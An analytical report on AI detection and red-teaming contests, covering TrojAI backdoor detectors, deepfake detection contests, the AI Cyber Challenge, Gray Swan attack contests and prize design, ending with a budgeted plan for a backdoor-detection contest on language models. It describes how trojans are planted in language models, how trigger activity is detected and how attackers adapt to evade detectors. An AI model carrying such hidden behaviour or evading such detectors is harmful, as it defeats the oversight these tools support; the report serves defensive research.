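The programme's final report has a section on commercial and governmental impact, but most of it describes the threat. It names no agency or company that uses a TrojAI detector, though an intelligence agency might use one without announcing it. Reese and colleagues write that the programme proved the tools can help to secure AI systems that organisations are deploying, but they base this on the programme's own tests rather than on a record of use. They add that other programmes at IARPA and at DARPA, the US defence research agency, are looking to continue the work, but don't name them.

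Many of the detectors were hard to use in practice because they learned from a large set of models labelled clean or trojaned, whereas someone who downloads a single model from the internet has only that model. Late in the programme, the teams worked on detectors that needed little or no such reference material. One of the most successful methods trains several "student" networks to imitate the suspect model and then runs a statistical test on the size of their weights. A trojaned model tends to differ from its students, presumably because they learn its ordinary behaviour better than its hidden behaviour. This is closer to what such a user needs, though Reese and colleagues call the problem theoretically very hard, especially when an attacker has used cryptography to hide the trojan.

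### The British contest and a purchase from another firm

The Home Office's 2024 deepfake contest had a clearer route to use, because the officials who might buy a tool helped to run it. According to ACE's *Innovating to detect deepfakes and protect the public*, teams made 17 submissions after eight weeks of work, and the organisers chose six to demonstrate to officials and other possible users. Four went on to benchmark tests and user trials. They came from the engineering firm Frazer-Nash, Oxford Wave Research, the University of Southampton and the software company Naimuri.

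Some of the four methods were existing products and others were early prototypes, so the contest was not responsible for all of their development. The annual review by ACE (2025) reports that the most promising entries were still in testing in July 2025, and it names no buyer.

In March 2026, the Home Office bought a detection tool from CameraForensics, which was not among the six finalists. Contracts Finder's *CAID GSAM Detection Tool & Data Visualisation Capability* (2026), the official award notice, records a payment of about £279,000 for two years from April 2026. The licence covers about 100 investigators who use CAID, the national database of child abuse images. The Home Office chose the product from a government catalogue. The notice doesn't explain the abbreviation GSAM, so the tool's exact purpose is uncertain.

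CameraForensics had worked with ACE on a separate project about where deepfake detection would be most useful in police investigations. That project was meant to lead to a prototype or a trial of an existing tool, so it may have helped bring about the purchase, but neither document links the two. The notice doesn't mention the deepfake contest either. The Home Office may still have bought a finalist's tool through another contract or department.

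### What Netflix kept and what it left out

In 2006 the film-rental company Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could improve its predictions of customers' film ratings by 10%. It measured error as

RMSE = √(average of (predicted rating − actual rating)²)

A year later, a team called Korbell won an interim award, the Progress Prize, for an 8.43% improvement. The team reported more than 2,000 hours of work, and its entry combined 107 algorithms. Amatriain's *Big & Personal*, a 2013 paper written at Netflix, explains that the company looked at the two best algorithms. Individually, they had errors of 0.891 and 0.899, and a simple blend of the two reached 0.88.

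Netflix put those two algorithms into production after its engineers reworked them. The original versions could handle 100 million ratings, while the company had more than five billion, and they could not adapt as customers added new ones. Both algorithms were still part of Netflix's recommendation system in 2013.

The entry that won the $1 million Netflix Prize in 2009 blended hundreds of models. Netflix tested some of the entry's new methods, but the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering work. By then the business was also moving from DVDs to streaming, where predicting a star rating mattered less than choosing what to show on the screen. According to Amatriain, the last part of the improvement took so much effort partly because people rate films inconsistently, which limits how accurate any prediction can be, and the 10% target was close to that limit.

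Most of the practical value that Netflix describes therefore came from two components of an earlier entry, rather than from the final ensemble that won the grand prize. A sponsor that judged the contest only by whether it deployed the grand-prize winner would have missed that value.

### Paying for use after the final

From 2023 to 2025, DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge, in which entrants built programs that find and repair software flaws without human help. After the final, DARPA and the health research agency ARPA-H added $1.4 million for teams that put their technology into software relevant to critical infrastructure, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* lists hospital systems among the possible uses. According to the news site CyberScoop, the money was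 for participants who could demonstrate that their technology was in use. The agencies announced the money with the final results, so the announcements can't show who has since earned it.

All seven finalists had to release their systems under an approved open-source licence. Seven months later, however, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, judged all seven "largely unusable" outside the teams that built them. They found three causes:

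- Each team had built its own version of the same supporting software, such as tools for tracking how much it spent on language models.
- The systems depended on the contest's cloud computers, which the organisers had shut down.
- Each system was a single block, so nobody could take the best bug finder from one team and the best repair tool from another.

The winning system, ATLANTIS, needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of cloud storage. Chin and colleagues moved it to their own framework, which runs without the cloud, and it found ten previously unknown bugs in eight open-source projects. Their verdict on the other systems may be a little harsh, since most of the researchers work at Georgia Tech, part of the winning team, and were proposing their own framework as the solution. Their table also shows that four of the seven teams had released a standalone version or a guide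 to running the system locally. In the August 2026 version of the paper, they applied the criticism to "the majority" of the systems.

Later results are more encouraging. Woeste, in *Hack to the Future*, reports that one finalist's system, FuzzingBrain, had found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 open-source projects. Maintainers had confirmed 43 of them and repaired 36. With the new framework, the winning team had found 25 in 16 projects, of which maintainers had fixed nine and confirmed another eight. Woeste works for a non-profit that handled bug reports from the contest, so she isn't a neutral observer, but anyone can check a repair to public code. A repair also meets the fifth step of the scale, because a maintainer decided to change the software. In her examples, the teams ran the tools themselves. There is weaker evidence that maintainers or hospitals run them routinely.

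Bug finders have a large advantage over deepfake detectors because they can prove that an alarm is right by supplying an input that crashes the faulty program. The maintainer can run that input, fix the bug and check that the program no longer crashes. A deepfake detector usually supplies only a probability, and somebody has to investigate further to learn whether the alarm is right. Even with proof, not every real bug leads to a decision. Engineers reproduced all 27 issues that teams reported in real software during the contest, but some fell outside what the projects treat as security problems.

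### Data and attacks that outlasted the entries

The test material from several contests has been used more widely than the winning programs. For example, later studies used Facebook's clips to test both detectors and human viewers. Meta also planned to release the original recordings of the actors, about 38 days of video, for research on deepfakes and other subjects.

Reese and colleagues report that researchers around the world used TrojAI's models to develop new methods. The programme's own testers reused them too. In one experiment, they took the language models from the April 2024 round and asked a new question, whether someone could tell from a model's internal activity that a trojan was active at that moment. They averaged the activity for inputs that set off the trojan, averaged it for other inputs, and used the difference between the two averages as a simple test:

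score = (internal activity for a new input) · (average with trojan active − average without)

The dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers item by item and adding the results. At the best layer for each trojan, the test had an average AUROC of 0.935. It was almost perfect (0.998) when the organisers had trained the model to give the planted answer straight after the trigger, and fell to 0.865 when the answer could come anywhere later. A defender would need examples of the trigger to build this test, so it doesn't replace a detector. The contest's models did make the experiment possible.

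Models have also moved between contests. TrojAI's testers studied a chat model that Rando's team had backdoored for the 2024 SaTML contest. The testers also entered their own tool, FEUD, in that year's SaTML contest on image classifiers. FEUD uses image generators to make a reconstructed trigger recognisable to people, and it had the second-highest recognition rate among the competitors.

In Britain, ACE concluded that the data for its first contest should have been closer to real operations. It used that experience to build a smaller "gold standard" dataset and a repeatable procedure for testing EVITA, a government tool for detecting AI-made content. So far, more has been published about these tests, and about the evaluation framework that the UK Government described in February 2026, than about the four entries that went to user trials.

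Attacks from red-teaming contests have probably come closest to everyday use. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about Gray Swan's 2025 contest, Zou called the successful attacks "super valuable data" because existing benchmarks contained nothing like them. He objected to such benchmarks partly because their attacks don't adapt to the system under test, a weakness that a saved collection of contest attacks eventually shares. Gray Swan has partly avoided this by training Shade, its adaptive automated attacker, on contest attacks and using it to test models such as Beam. That puts the attack data on at least the third step of the scale above, and arguably the fourth.

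It is less clear how much developers have trained models on the attacks. Developers in Gray Swan's later contest were allowed to do so, but neither that permission nor Zou's talk shows which of them did.

Attack results can change a product quickly when its owner runs the contest. Anthropic, for example, redesigned its classifiers to close gaps that bounty participants had found. The winners in that contest contributed a list of weaknesses, so nobody had to turn a winning program into a product.

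### Cost, licences and age

A contest that scores only accuracy rewards teams for adding more networks. The time limit in the 2020 deepfake contest averaged about 32 seconds of processing per ten-second clip, so an entry that used all of it would be too slow to keep up with a single live video stream. The limit was still too tight for some teams. Meta reports that an entry from Facebook's own researchers, who were not eligible for a prize, never reached the final leaderboard because of running-time problems.

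Combining entries takes even more computation. In tests by Trabelsi and colleagues, a user would have had to run four of the 2020 winners, most of which already combined several networks, to gain about two percentage points of accuracy over the best single one. That could be worthwhile for a court case but hardly for every video on a social network.

Cost can be a similar problem even when the average is low. DARPA's finalists spent about $152 per task in the final, which is cheap compared with many bug bounties. But Chin and colleagues warn that without spending controls, a single run can cost more than $1,000 an hour in language-model fees, which would matter to an open-source project with no budget.

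Facebook and DARPA both required open-source code, and Netflix received the source code of the Progress Prize entry. But a licence for the code doesn't settle whether a company may use everything that went into training the program. The team that lost first place in the 2020 deepfake contest had used outside videos without permission from the people in them. A company that adopted its detector would have had to decide whether to accept that risk.

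Even a cheap detector with a clear licence will become outdated. The detectors that won in 2020 were trained mainly on face swaps made in 2019, and a program that generates a whole scene may leave none of the same flaws. Chandra's team found that open-source detectors were close to useless on deepfakes from 2024 until it retrained them on newer examples. A buyer therefore needs a steady supply of labelled fakes and somebody to retrain the detector, as the contest winners have normally moved on to other work by then.

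The AI Cyber Challenge systems also need routine maintenance. They call language models through services that other companies keep changing, so each team has to keep updating its own connections, budget controls and installation scripts, and a prize for the final score doesn't pay for that work.

### False alarms when most videos are real

For a platform that scans everything, false alarms may be the hardest problem. Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine videos. How often it is right when it raises an alarm depends on how common fakes are:

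share of alarms that are right = (p × t) ÷ (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of videos that are fake, t is the share of fakes the detector catches and f is the share of genuine videos it flags. If one video in 1,000 is fake, the result is

0.001 × 0.90 ÷ (0.001 × 0.90 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 1.8%

The table shows the same detector on 100,000 videos with different shares of fakes.

| Share of videos that are fake | Fakes caught | Genuine videos flagged | Alarms that are right |
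|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 20 | 4,500 | 4,750 | 49% |
| 1 in 2 | 45,000 | 2,500 | 95% |

In the first row, people would have to check 5,085 alarms to find 90 fakes, which would take about 170 hours at two minutes each. For half of the alarms to be right, the detector could flag only about one genuine video in 1,100. A false-alarm rate of 1% is about ten times as high, and no entry in the 2025 SAFE video contest was usable below 1%.

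The last row is closer to the situation of a fact-checker who receives only videos that somebody already suspects. The detector is the same in every row, so a tool that is hopeless for scanning a platform may be quite useful to a newsroom. Contest test sets are often about half fake, so their results look more like the last row than the first.

In police work, a mistake can do much more harm than wasting two minutes of somebody's time. ACE heard that officers may find up to a million child abuse images on one seized phone. If a phone held a million and nearly all were genuine, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would label about 50,000 real photographs as artificial, and an officer who trusted those labels might stop looking for a real child.

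In a British election pilot, a scanning system kept the number of alarms manageable. Ball (2026), in *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours*, reports that the Electoral Commission used AI to analyse about three million posts during the local elections of May 2026. The system flagged 147 items, or about one post in 20,000. Human reviewers judged ten of these misleading, and the commission referred those ten to social media companies or the police. A detector that flagged 5% of genuine posts would have produced about 150,000 false alarms.

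Ten out of 147 is about 7%, but the other 137 were not necessarily errors, because a post can be fake without being misleading enough to act on. The figures also don't show how many deepfakes the system missed. The pilot reached the fifth step, since its alarms led to referrals, but nothing in the report connects the system to a contest.

Lawmakers have so far been less willing to depend on detection. Mortimer (2026) reports in *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians* that the British government rejected calls for such a ban because there was no "reliable" way to tell what is real online. The government had already funded two rounds of its deepfake contest. Its position is consistent, because the Electoral Commission's staff could check 147 items by hand and ignore the mistakes, whereas enforcing a ban would mean establishing that one particular video was fake. Even a detector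 whose alarms were right 95% of the time would be wrong about one accused video in 20.

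## What the record says about a funder's design choices

Before any team enters, a funder has made most of the choices that determine what a contest can deliver. Detector contests provide good evidence on a few of these choices. On others, the best evidence comes from economists' studies of prizes for farm machinery, software and new companies.

### Who pays when nothing works

A funder pays for a grant even if the research fails, while teams that fail to win a prize lose their time, although the funder has still paid for the data and tests. Under a bounty, attackers bear the risk of finding nothing, but if that happens, the system's owner may pay nothing and learn little. Detector contests often mix these arrangements. IARPA paid its TrojAI teams for research, and Amazon sponsored each of its ten university teams with $250,000.

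Entrants together often spend more than the prize is worth. In its review of the evidence on innovation prizes, the research organisation Rethink Priorities guesses that large prizes attract 2 to 10 times their value in private money. It did not check the underlying figures, which may over-represent successful prizes. The economic historian Zorina Khan, whose work the review discusses, counts the unsuccessful entrants' efforts as a loss to society. Her objection is somewhat persuasive when hundreds of teams build much the same detector, but less so when they publish what they learned.

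A common rule of thumb is to offer a prize when the goal is clear but the method is not. A prize therefore suits finding a new kind of trojan detector better than maintaining an existing one, for which a contract is enough.

There is little proof that prizes cause innovation. Rethink Priorities found only one study that established this effect for prizes with a goal set in advance. That study, *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* by Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, examined awards that the Royal Agricultural Society of England made between 1839 and 1939. The prizes drew many more competitors and seem to have improved the quality of patents, and medals had a larger effect than money.

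### Prize size and the number of teams

Rethink Priorities found only a weak link between the size of a prize and the innovation that followed. Trojan contests fit this pattern, since the European Space Agency's $1,000 contest attracted 217 teams and the $50,000 Trojan Detection Challenge attracted 193. The contests had different tasks and ran on different websites, so this comparison is weak evidence at most.

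Adding teams to a contest can help or hurt the results. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, studied 9,661 programming contests in which different numbers of people worked on the same problems. Extra rivals made people try less hard, because each had a smaller chance of winning, but also made it more likely that somebody would find an exceptionally good solution. For problems with no established approach, the second effect outweighed the first.

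*Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, by Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, covers 755 contests with random assignment. Most people did worse when they faced more rivals, but the most skilled did better. An open contest therefore makes sense for a new detection method, or for attacks in which the best few people matter most.

Funders can also divide the money over time. In *Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests* (2023), Lemus and Marshall modelled 57 Kaggle contests with an average prize of $30,489 and 894 players. A team has reason to work early if

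(chance of leading midway × interim prize) + (chance of winning × final prize) > cost of the work

Suppose early work costs a team $5,000 and gives it a 10% chance of leading midway and a 4% chance of winning. With a single final prize of $100,000, the expected return on that work is $4,000, so the team waits. If the sponsor instead pays $30,000 to the midway leader and $70,000 to the winner, the expected return is $5,800, which is more than the work costs.

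In the model, well-chosen early prizes achieved the same results as a single final prize with about half the money. The best design paid one prize to the first team to pass a milestone score and another to the final winner. A randomised trial with student teams split the money 30/70 and found even larger gains. But both studies measured success by the contest score, so an early prize could also reward overfitting.

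*The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance*, by Graff Zivin and Lyons, reports that winner-takes-all prizes produced more novel work than shared ones in a 184-person software contest they ran. But another study in the Rethink Priorities review found that people who won nothing in one contest tried less hard in the next. A funder who plans several rounds should probably reward more than one team.

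Winning can also bring in outside money. Barrows compared start-ups that narrowly won with those that narrowly lost across 460 competitions, and found that winning raised later financing by about $260,000. Medium-sized prizes accounted for most of the benefit. Many detector teams are students or hobbyists with no company to invest in, so they may benefit much less.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

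The Inverse Scaling Prize of 2022 offered up to $250,000 and paid $55,000. The organisers asked for tasks on which language models do worse as they get larger. Such tasks might reveal harmful behaviour that training encourages. The prize received 99 submissions over two rounds (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, *Inverse Scaling*, 2023). The organisers had planned one grand prize of $100,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and ten third prizes of $5,000. They awarded 11 third prizes and no grand or second prizes.

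To win one of the larger prizes, a task had to show that bigger models did worse and that this would have serious consequences in the real world. Many tasks showed only the worse performance. In one winning task, for instance, the model had to finish a famous quotation with the wrong word.

The organisers tested the submissions well. Entrants could try their tasks on public models, and the organisers ran them on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind in case a task exploited the quirks of one model family. Contractors checked a sample of the answers, because anyone could make large models look worse by mislabelling correct answers. First-round entrants received reviews and could improve their submissions for the second round.

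Some of the trends later reversed. The largest version of Google's PaLM did better than mid-sized versions on several winning tasks, and GPT-4 did well on a betting task that earlier models had done poorly on. A commenter on the organisers' announcement, *inverse scaling prize second round winners*, suggested keeping half of such tasks secret to test future models.

The low payout was not necessarily a failure, since the organisers kept to their criteria and the winning tasks helped researchers discover that trends can reverse. But "importance" is a matter of opinion, so entrants could not easily judge the risk they were taking. By contrast, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano reported in *From Announcement* that they paid $15,000 in the first round of the AI Alignment Prize, instead of the planned $5,000, because the entries were better than they had hoped.

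### A method, a measurement or a set of attacks

A funder who wants a new method has to reward an explanation as well as a score. In 2025, ARC Prize, a contest on reasoning puzzles, paid $50,000 for the best paper and $25,000 for the highest score. Detector contests have mostly paid for scores and received large ensembles of models. No one seems to have tested whether paper prizes produce better detectors, but they require little beyond the time of expert judges.

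A measurement costs more because most of the money goes into test data. But contests have delivered measurements more reliably than any other product, and a measurement is still useful if every entry is poor.

Attacks are the cheapest to collect. The prizes in Gray Swan's two 2025 contests came to about 10 and 15 cents per attempt, not counting platform and judging costs. Developers can use the attacks quickly, but a set of attacks doesn't reliably measure safety. A funder who also wants a reliable measure has to fix the number of attempts and define success in advance.

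### What to hide and when to make it

Strong evidence supports including hidden data from a new source, because most of the large drops in score came from new sources or new kinds of fake.

Organisers can also make the test data after entries close, so that it can't leak and nobody can tune a detector to it. There is little evidence for this approach. The 2022 trojan contest came close to it when its organisers built the final-round networks with a method that a contestant had invented in the first round. The main drawbacks are a delay of some months and the risk that the new data has faults that nobody has time to fix.

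NIST considered sending the test models to the TrojAI teams, which would have been easier for everyone. According to Reese and colleagues, it decided against this because people could then have solved the problem by hand. Withholding the models required extra engineering, since the teams' research code had to run unattended. NIST supplied a template and a small practice server where teams could find errors beforehand.

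A leaderboard reveals information about the test, but it also motivates entrants. In *Dynamic Tournament Design* (2018), Lemus and Marshall modelled 55 Kaggle contests and found that results depended more on what entrants could see than on how sponsors divided the prizes or limited entry. In *Prizes and Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (2026), Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo show in theory that a sponsor can get the most effort by withholding feedback at first and then announcing each success immediately. Their model maximises total effort, whereas a detector contest needs one very good entry. A leaderboard that allows each team only a few submissions seems a reasonable compromise.

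### Whether attackers may adapt

The evidence is strongest on whether to let attackers study a detector. The denoiser that won in 2017 failed completely against two researchers who could study its code. A funder who wants to know whether a detector will withstand an informed opponent has to allow this.

It is less clear how much attacking is enough. Anthropic's bounty participants needed an average of 27 hours per full break, so a weekend event could easily miss a serious flaw.

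Letting people build better trojans also carries a risk. Mazeika and colleagues limited their attackers to small networks that recognise handwritten digits, so that nobody would create a harmful trojan in an advanced model. A contest on language models is somewhat riskier, but organisers can reduce the danger by using fictional products or nonsense phrases as the hidden behaviour and by keeping the attackers' models private until defenders have studied them.

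### The metric and the cost of running a detector

Hopf and colleagues chose AUROC for their 2026 deepfake contest because it needs no threshold, but anyone who uses a detector to flag cases has to set one. A strict false-alarm limit can change which entry is best, as it did in the Inclusion 2024 contest. A funder with a particular use in mind should therefore rank entries by the share of bad cases they catch at a fixed false-alarm rate.

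That requires many clean items. If a detector's true false-alarm rate is f, the chance that it raises no false alarms on n independent clean items is

P(no false alarms) = (1 − f)^n

To rule out a false-alarm rate of 1% with 95% confidence, a detector must raise no false alarms on 299 clean examples. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000. Real photographs cost very little, but if a trained language model costs $100, the clean models alone would cost about $30,000 for the first test and $300,000 for the second. With six clean models, a perfect result would still be compatible with a false-alarm rate of 39% at the same confidence level.

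Computing limits protect the organiser as well as the user. If all 2,114 entrants in the 2020 deepfake contest had used their full 90 hours for each of two final entries, the organisers would have needed about 380,000 hours of graphics processor time. ARC Prize publishes the cost per task, which was $0.20 in 2025, beside the score, so readers can judge whether a better result is worth the price.

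### One event or several

Repeating a contest lets the organisers correct their mistakes. NIST replaced fixed trigger phrases after language models learned them too well, and seven of the Inverse Scaling Prize's 11 winners came from its second round. Rounds that build on earlier ones also show whether a detector works on new kinds of model. But repeated rounds take time and labour; TrojAI ran for years and occupied four testing organisations. If a funder can afford only one event, a final test on new data followed by a re-attack gives some of the same information.

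### Outside data, licences and code

The record contains only individual cases, with no comparison of different rules under the same conditions. The organisers of the 2020 deepfake contest allowed outside data but announced too late what proof of permission they required, and the original winner lost first place. The organisers of the 2022 trojan contest banned training extra networks, and they enforced the ban by relying on the teams' honesty and checking the winners' code by hand. Providing a list of approved data and answering questions in public within a week would prevent most disputes at little cost.

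After DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, outside researchers found that an open-source licence alone doesn't make code usable. TrojAI had a better rule, which required official entries to be able to retrain themselves on a new set of models as well as assess a single model. A funder can test this before paying by asking someone outside the team to install the detector and retrain it.

### Known budgets and money for later

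Few sponsors publish what they spent apart from prizes.

| Contest | Prize money | Other known costs or work |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake Detection Challenge, 2019–2020 | $1 million | About $10 million for the whole project, plus $1 million in computing credits |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, 2022 | $50,000 | 8,000 trained networks |
| Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022 | $250,000 offered, $55,000 paid | Tests on private models and checks by contractors |
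| Gray Swan agent contest, 2025 | $171,800 | Judging of about 1.8 million attempts |
| Trojan Horse Hunt, 2025 | $1,000 | 45 forecasting models |

Facebook's prizes came to about a tenth of its spending. Jim English, an expert quoted by Rethink Priorities, gives a similar ratio for prizes in general. He says a sponsor might expect a $50,000 prize to cost $75,000 a year to run, when it could cost $500,000 or more. The similarity may be a coincidence, because he was thinking largely of publicity and administration, while Facebook had to hire actors and make fakes. Small contests rely on academics who donate their time. The Inverse Scaling Prize had some outside help, including a $49,500 grant from Open Philanthropy.

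Evidence is still scarce on payments for later use, such as the $1.4 million from DARPA and ARPA-H, but prizes without such payments have a poor record. Most winning detectors have had no paid maintainer, and their sponsors rarely paid anyone to attack them again.

### A worked design for $1 million

Suppose a funder wants a detector that checks whether someone has hidden a behaviour in a language model of about 8 billion parameters. The detector gets the model's weights, but no example of an input that triggers the behaviour and no clean copy of the model.

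| Budget line | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Organiser's models, for training and testing | $170,000 | Judgement |
| Three outside groups that plant trojans after entries close | $150,000 | Strong evidence for new sources, little for the timing |
| Testing on the organiser's machines | $160,000 | Good evidence from TrojAI for the method, judgement for the price |
| Prizes for detectors | $180,000 | Weak evidence that a larger sum would add little |
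| Prizes for attackers | $120,000 | Strong evidence for re-attack, judgement for the amount |
| Computing grants for entrants | $60,000 | One contest in which two of three winning teams needed them |
| A year of maintenance and a trial with a user | $120,000 | Individual cases only |
| Statistician, legal advice and publicity | $40,000 | Judgement |

The amounts assume that each model takes 40 hours to make on a graphics processor that costs $2.50 an hour, or $100 per model. The organiser builds 600 models and each outside group builds 200, at a total computing cost of $120,000. The rest of the money in those two lines pays for people.

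If 40 teams each submit one detector a week for 12 weeks, and each detector spends half an hour on each of 100 practice models, the computing costs $60,000. The final test of ten detectors on 800 hidden models adds $10,000. Doubling the half-hour limit would add $70,000, so a funder has to include the limit in the budget from the start.

The timetable covers 29 months:

- **Months 1–5:** The organiser builds 200 training models, 100 practice models and 100 models for checking the milestone, and tries existing detectors on them.
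- **Months 6–8:** Teams submit detectors. The first to beat the best existing detector by a set margin wins $54,000, provided that it also does so on the milestone models, for which the organiser publishes no scores.
- **End of month 8:** Teams hand in their final code and a fixed threshold.
- **Months 9–11:** The organiser and the three outside groups each make 100 trojaned and 100 clean models, using methods that they keep secret from one another.
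- **Month 12:** The organiser runs the ten best detectors on all 800.
- **Months 13–16:** Attackers receive the code of the three leading detectors and build trojans to evade them. After two months, the defenders get one month to change their detectors, and the attackers then get another month.
- **Month 17:** The organiser publishes the results and pays the final prizes.
- **Months 18–29:** A paid maintainer looks after the best detector, and at least one organisation that downloads models tries it.

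Every clean model goes through the same extra training as a trojaned one but learns no hidden behaviour, so a detector can't win just by recognising the extra training. Some trojans should work only a fifth of the time, because detectors that were perfect on reliable trojans in TrojAI did much worse on weaker ones. Some trojans should react to a topic instead of a fixed phrase.

The organiser should announce the rule for failure before the contest opens. A detector succeeds if it meets all three conditions at its fixed threshold:

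1. It raises no more than four false alarms on the 400 clean models.
2. It catches at least 50 of the 100 trojans from each of the four builders.
3. It catches at least a quarter of the working trojans from the last month of attacks, after a repeat of the clean-model test.

These limits are judgements, and a funder with a particular user in mind should adjust them. Four false alarms in 400 is 1%, but the true rate could still be as high as 2.3%. A detector with a true catch rate of 60% for each builder's trojans would fail the second condition by chance about 7% of the time. Both calculations assume the models are independent, which is optimistic when many start from the same original model.

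If no detector succeeds, the organiser declares that the contest failed to find one. The three best teams still share $36,000, so they have some reason to enter again. The other $90,000 of the final prize pays for another round of attacks or a new set of test models.

The organiser needs a third verdict, "inconclusive", for contests in which the attackers hardly try. If fewer than five teams put in at least 40 hours each, the organiser should give that verdict, extend the attack phase and use unspent attack prize money to recruit specialists. Both thresholds are also judgements, since no contest has established how much attacking is enough.
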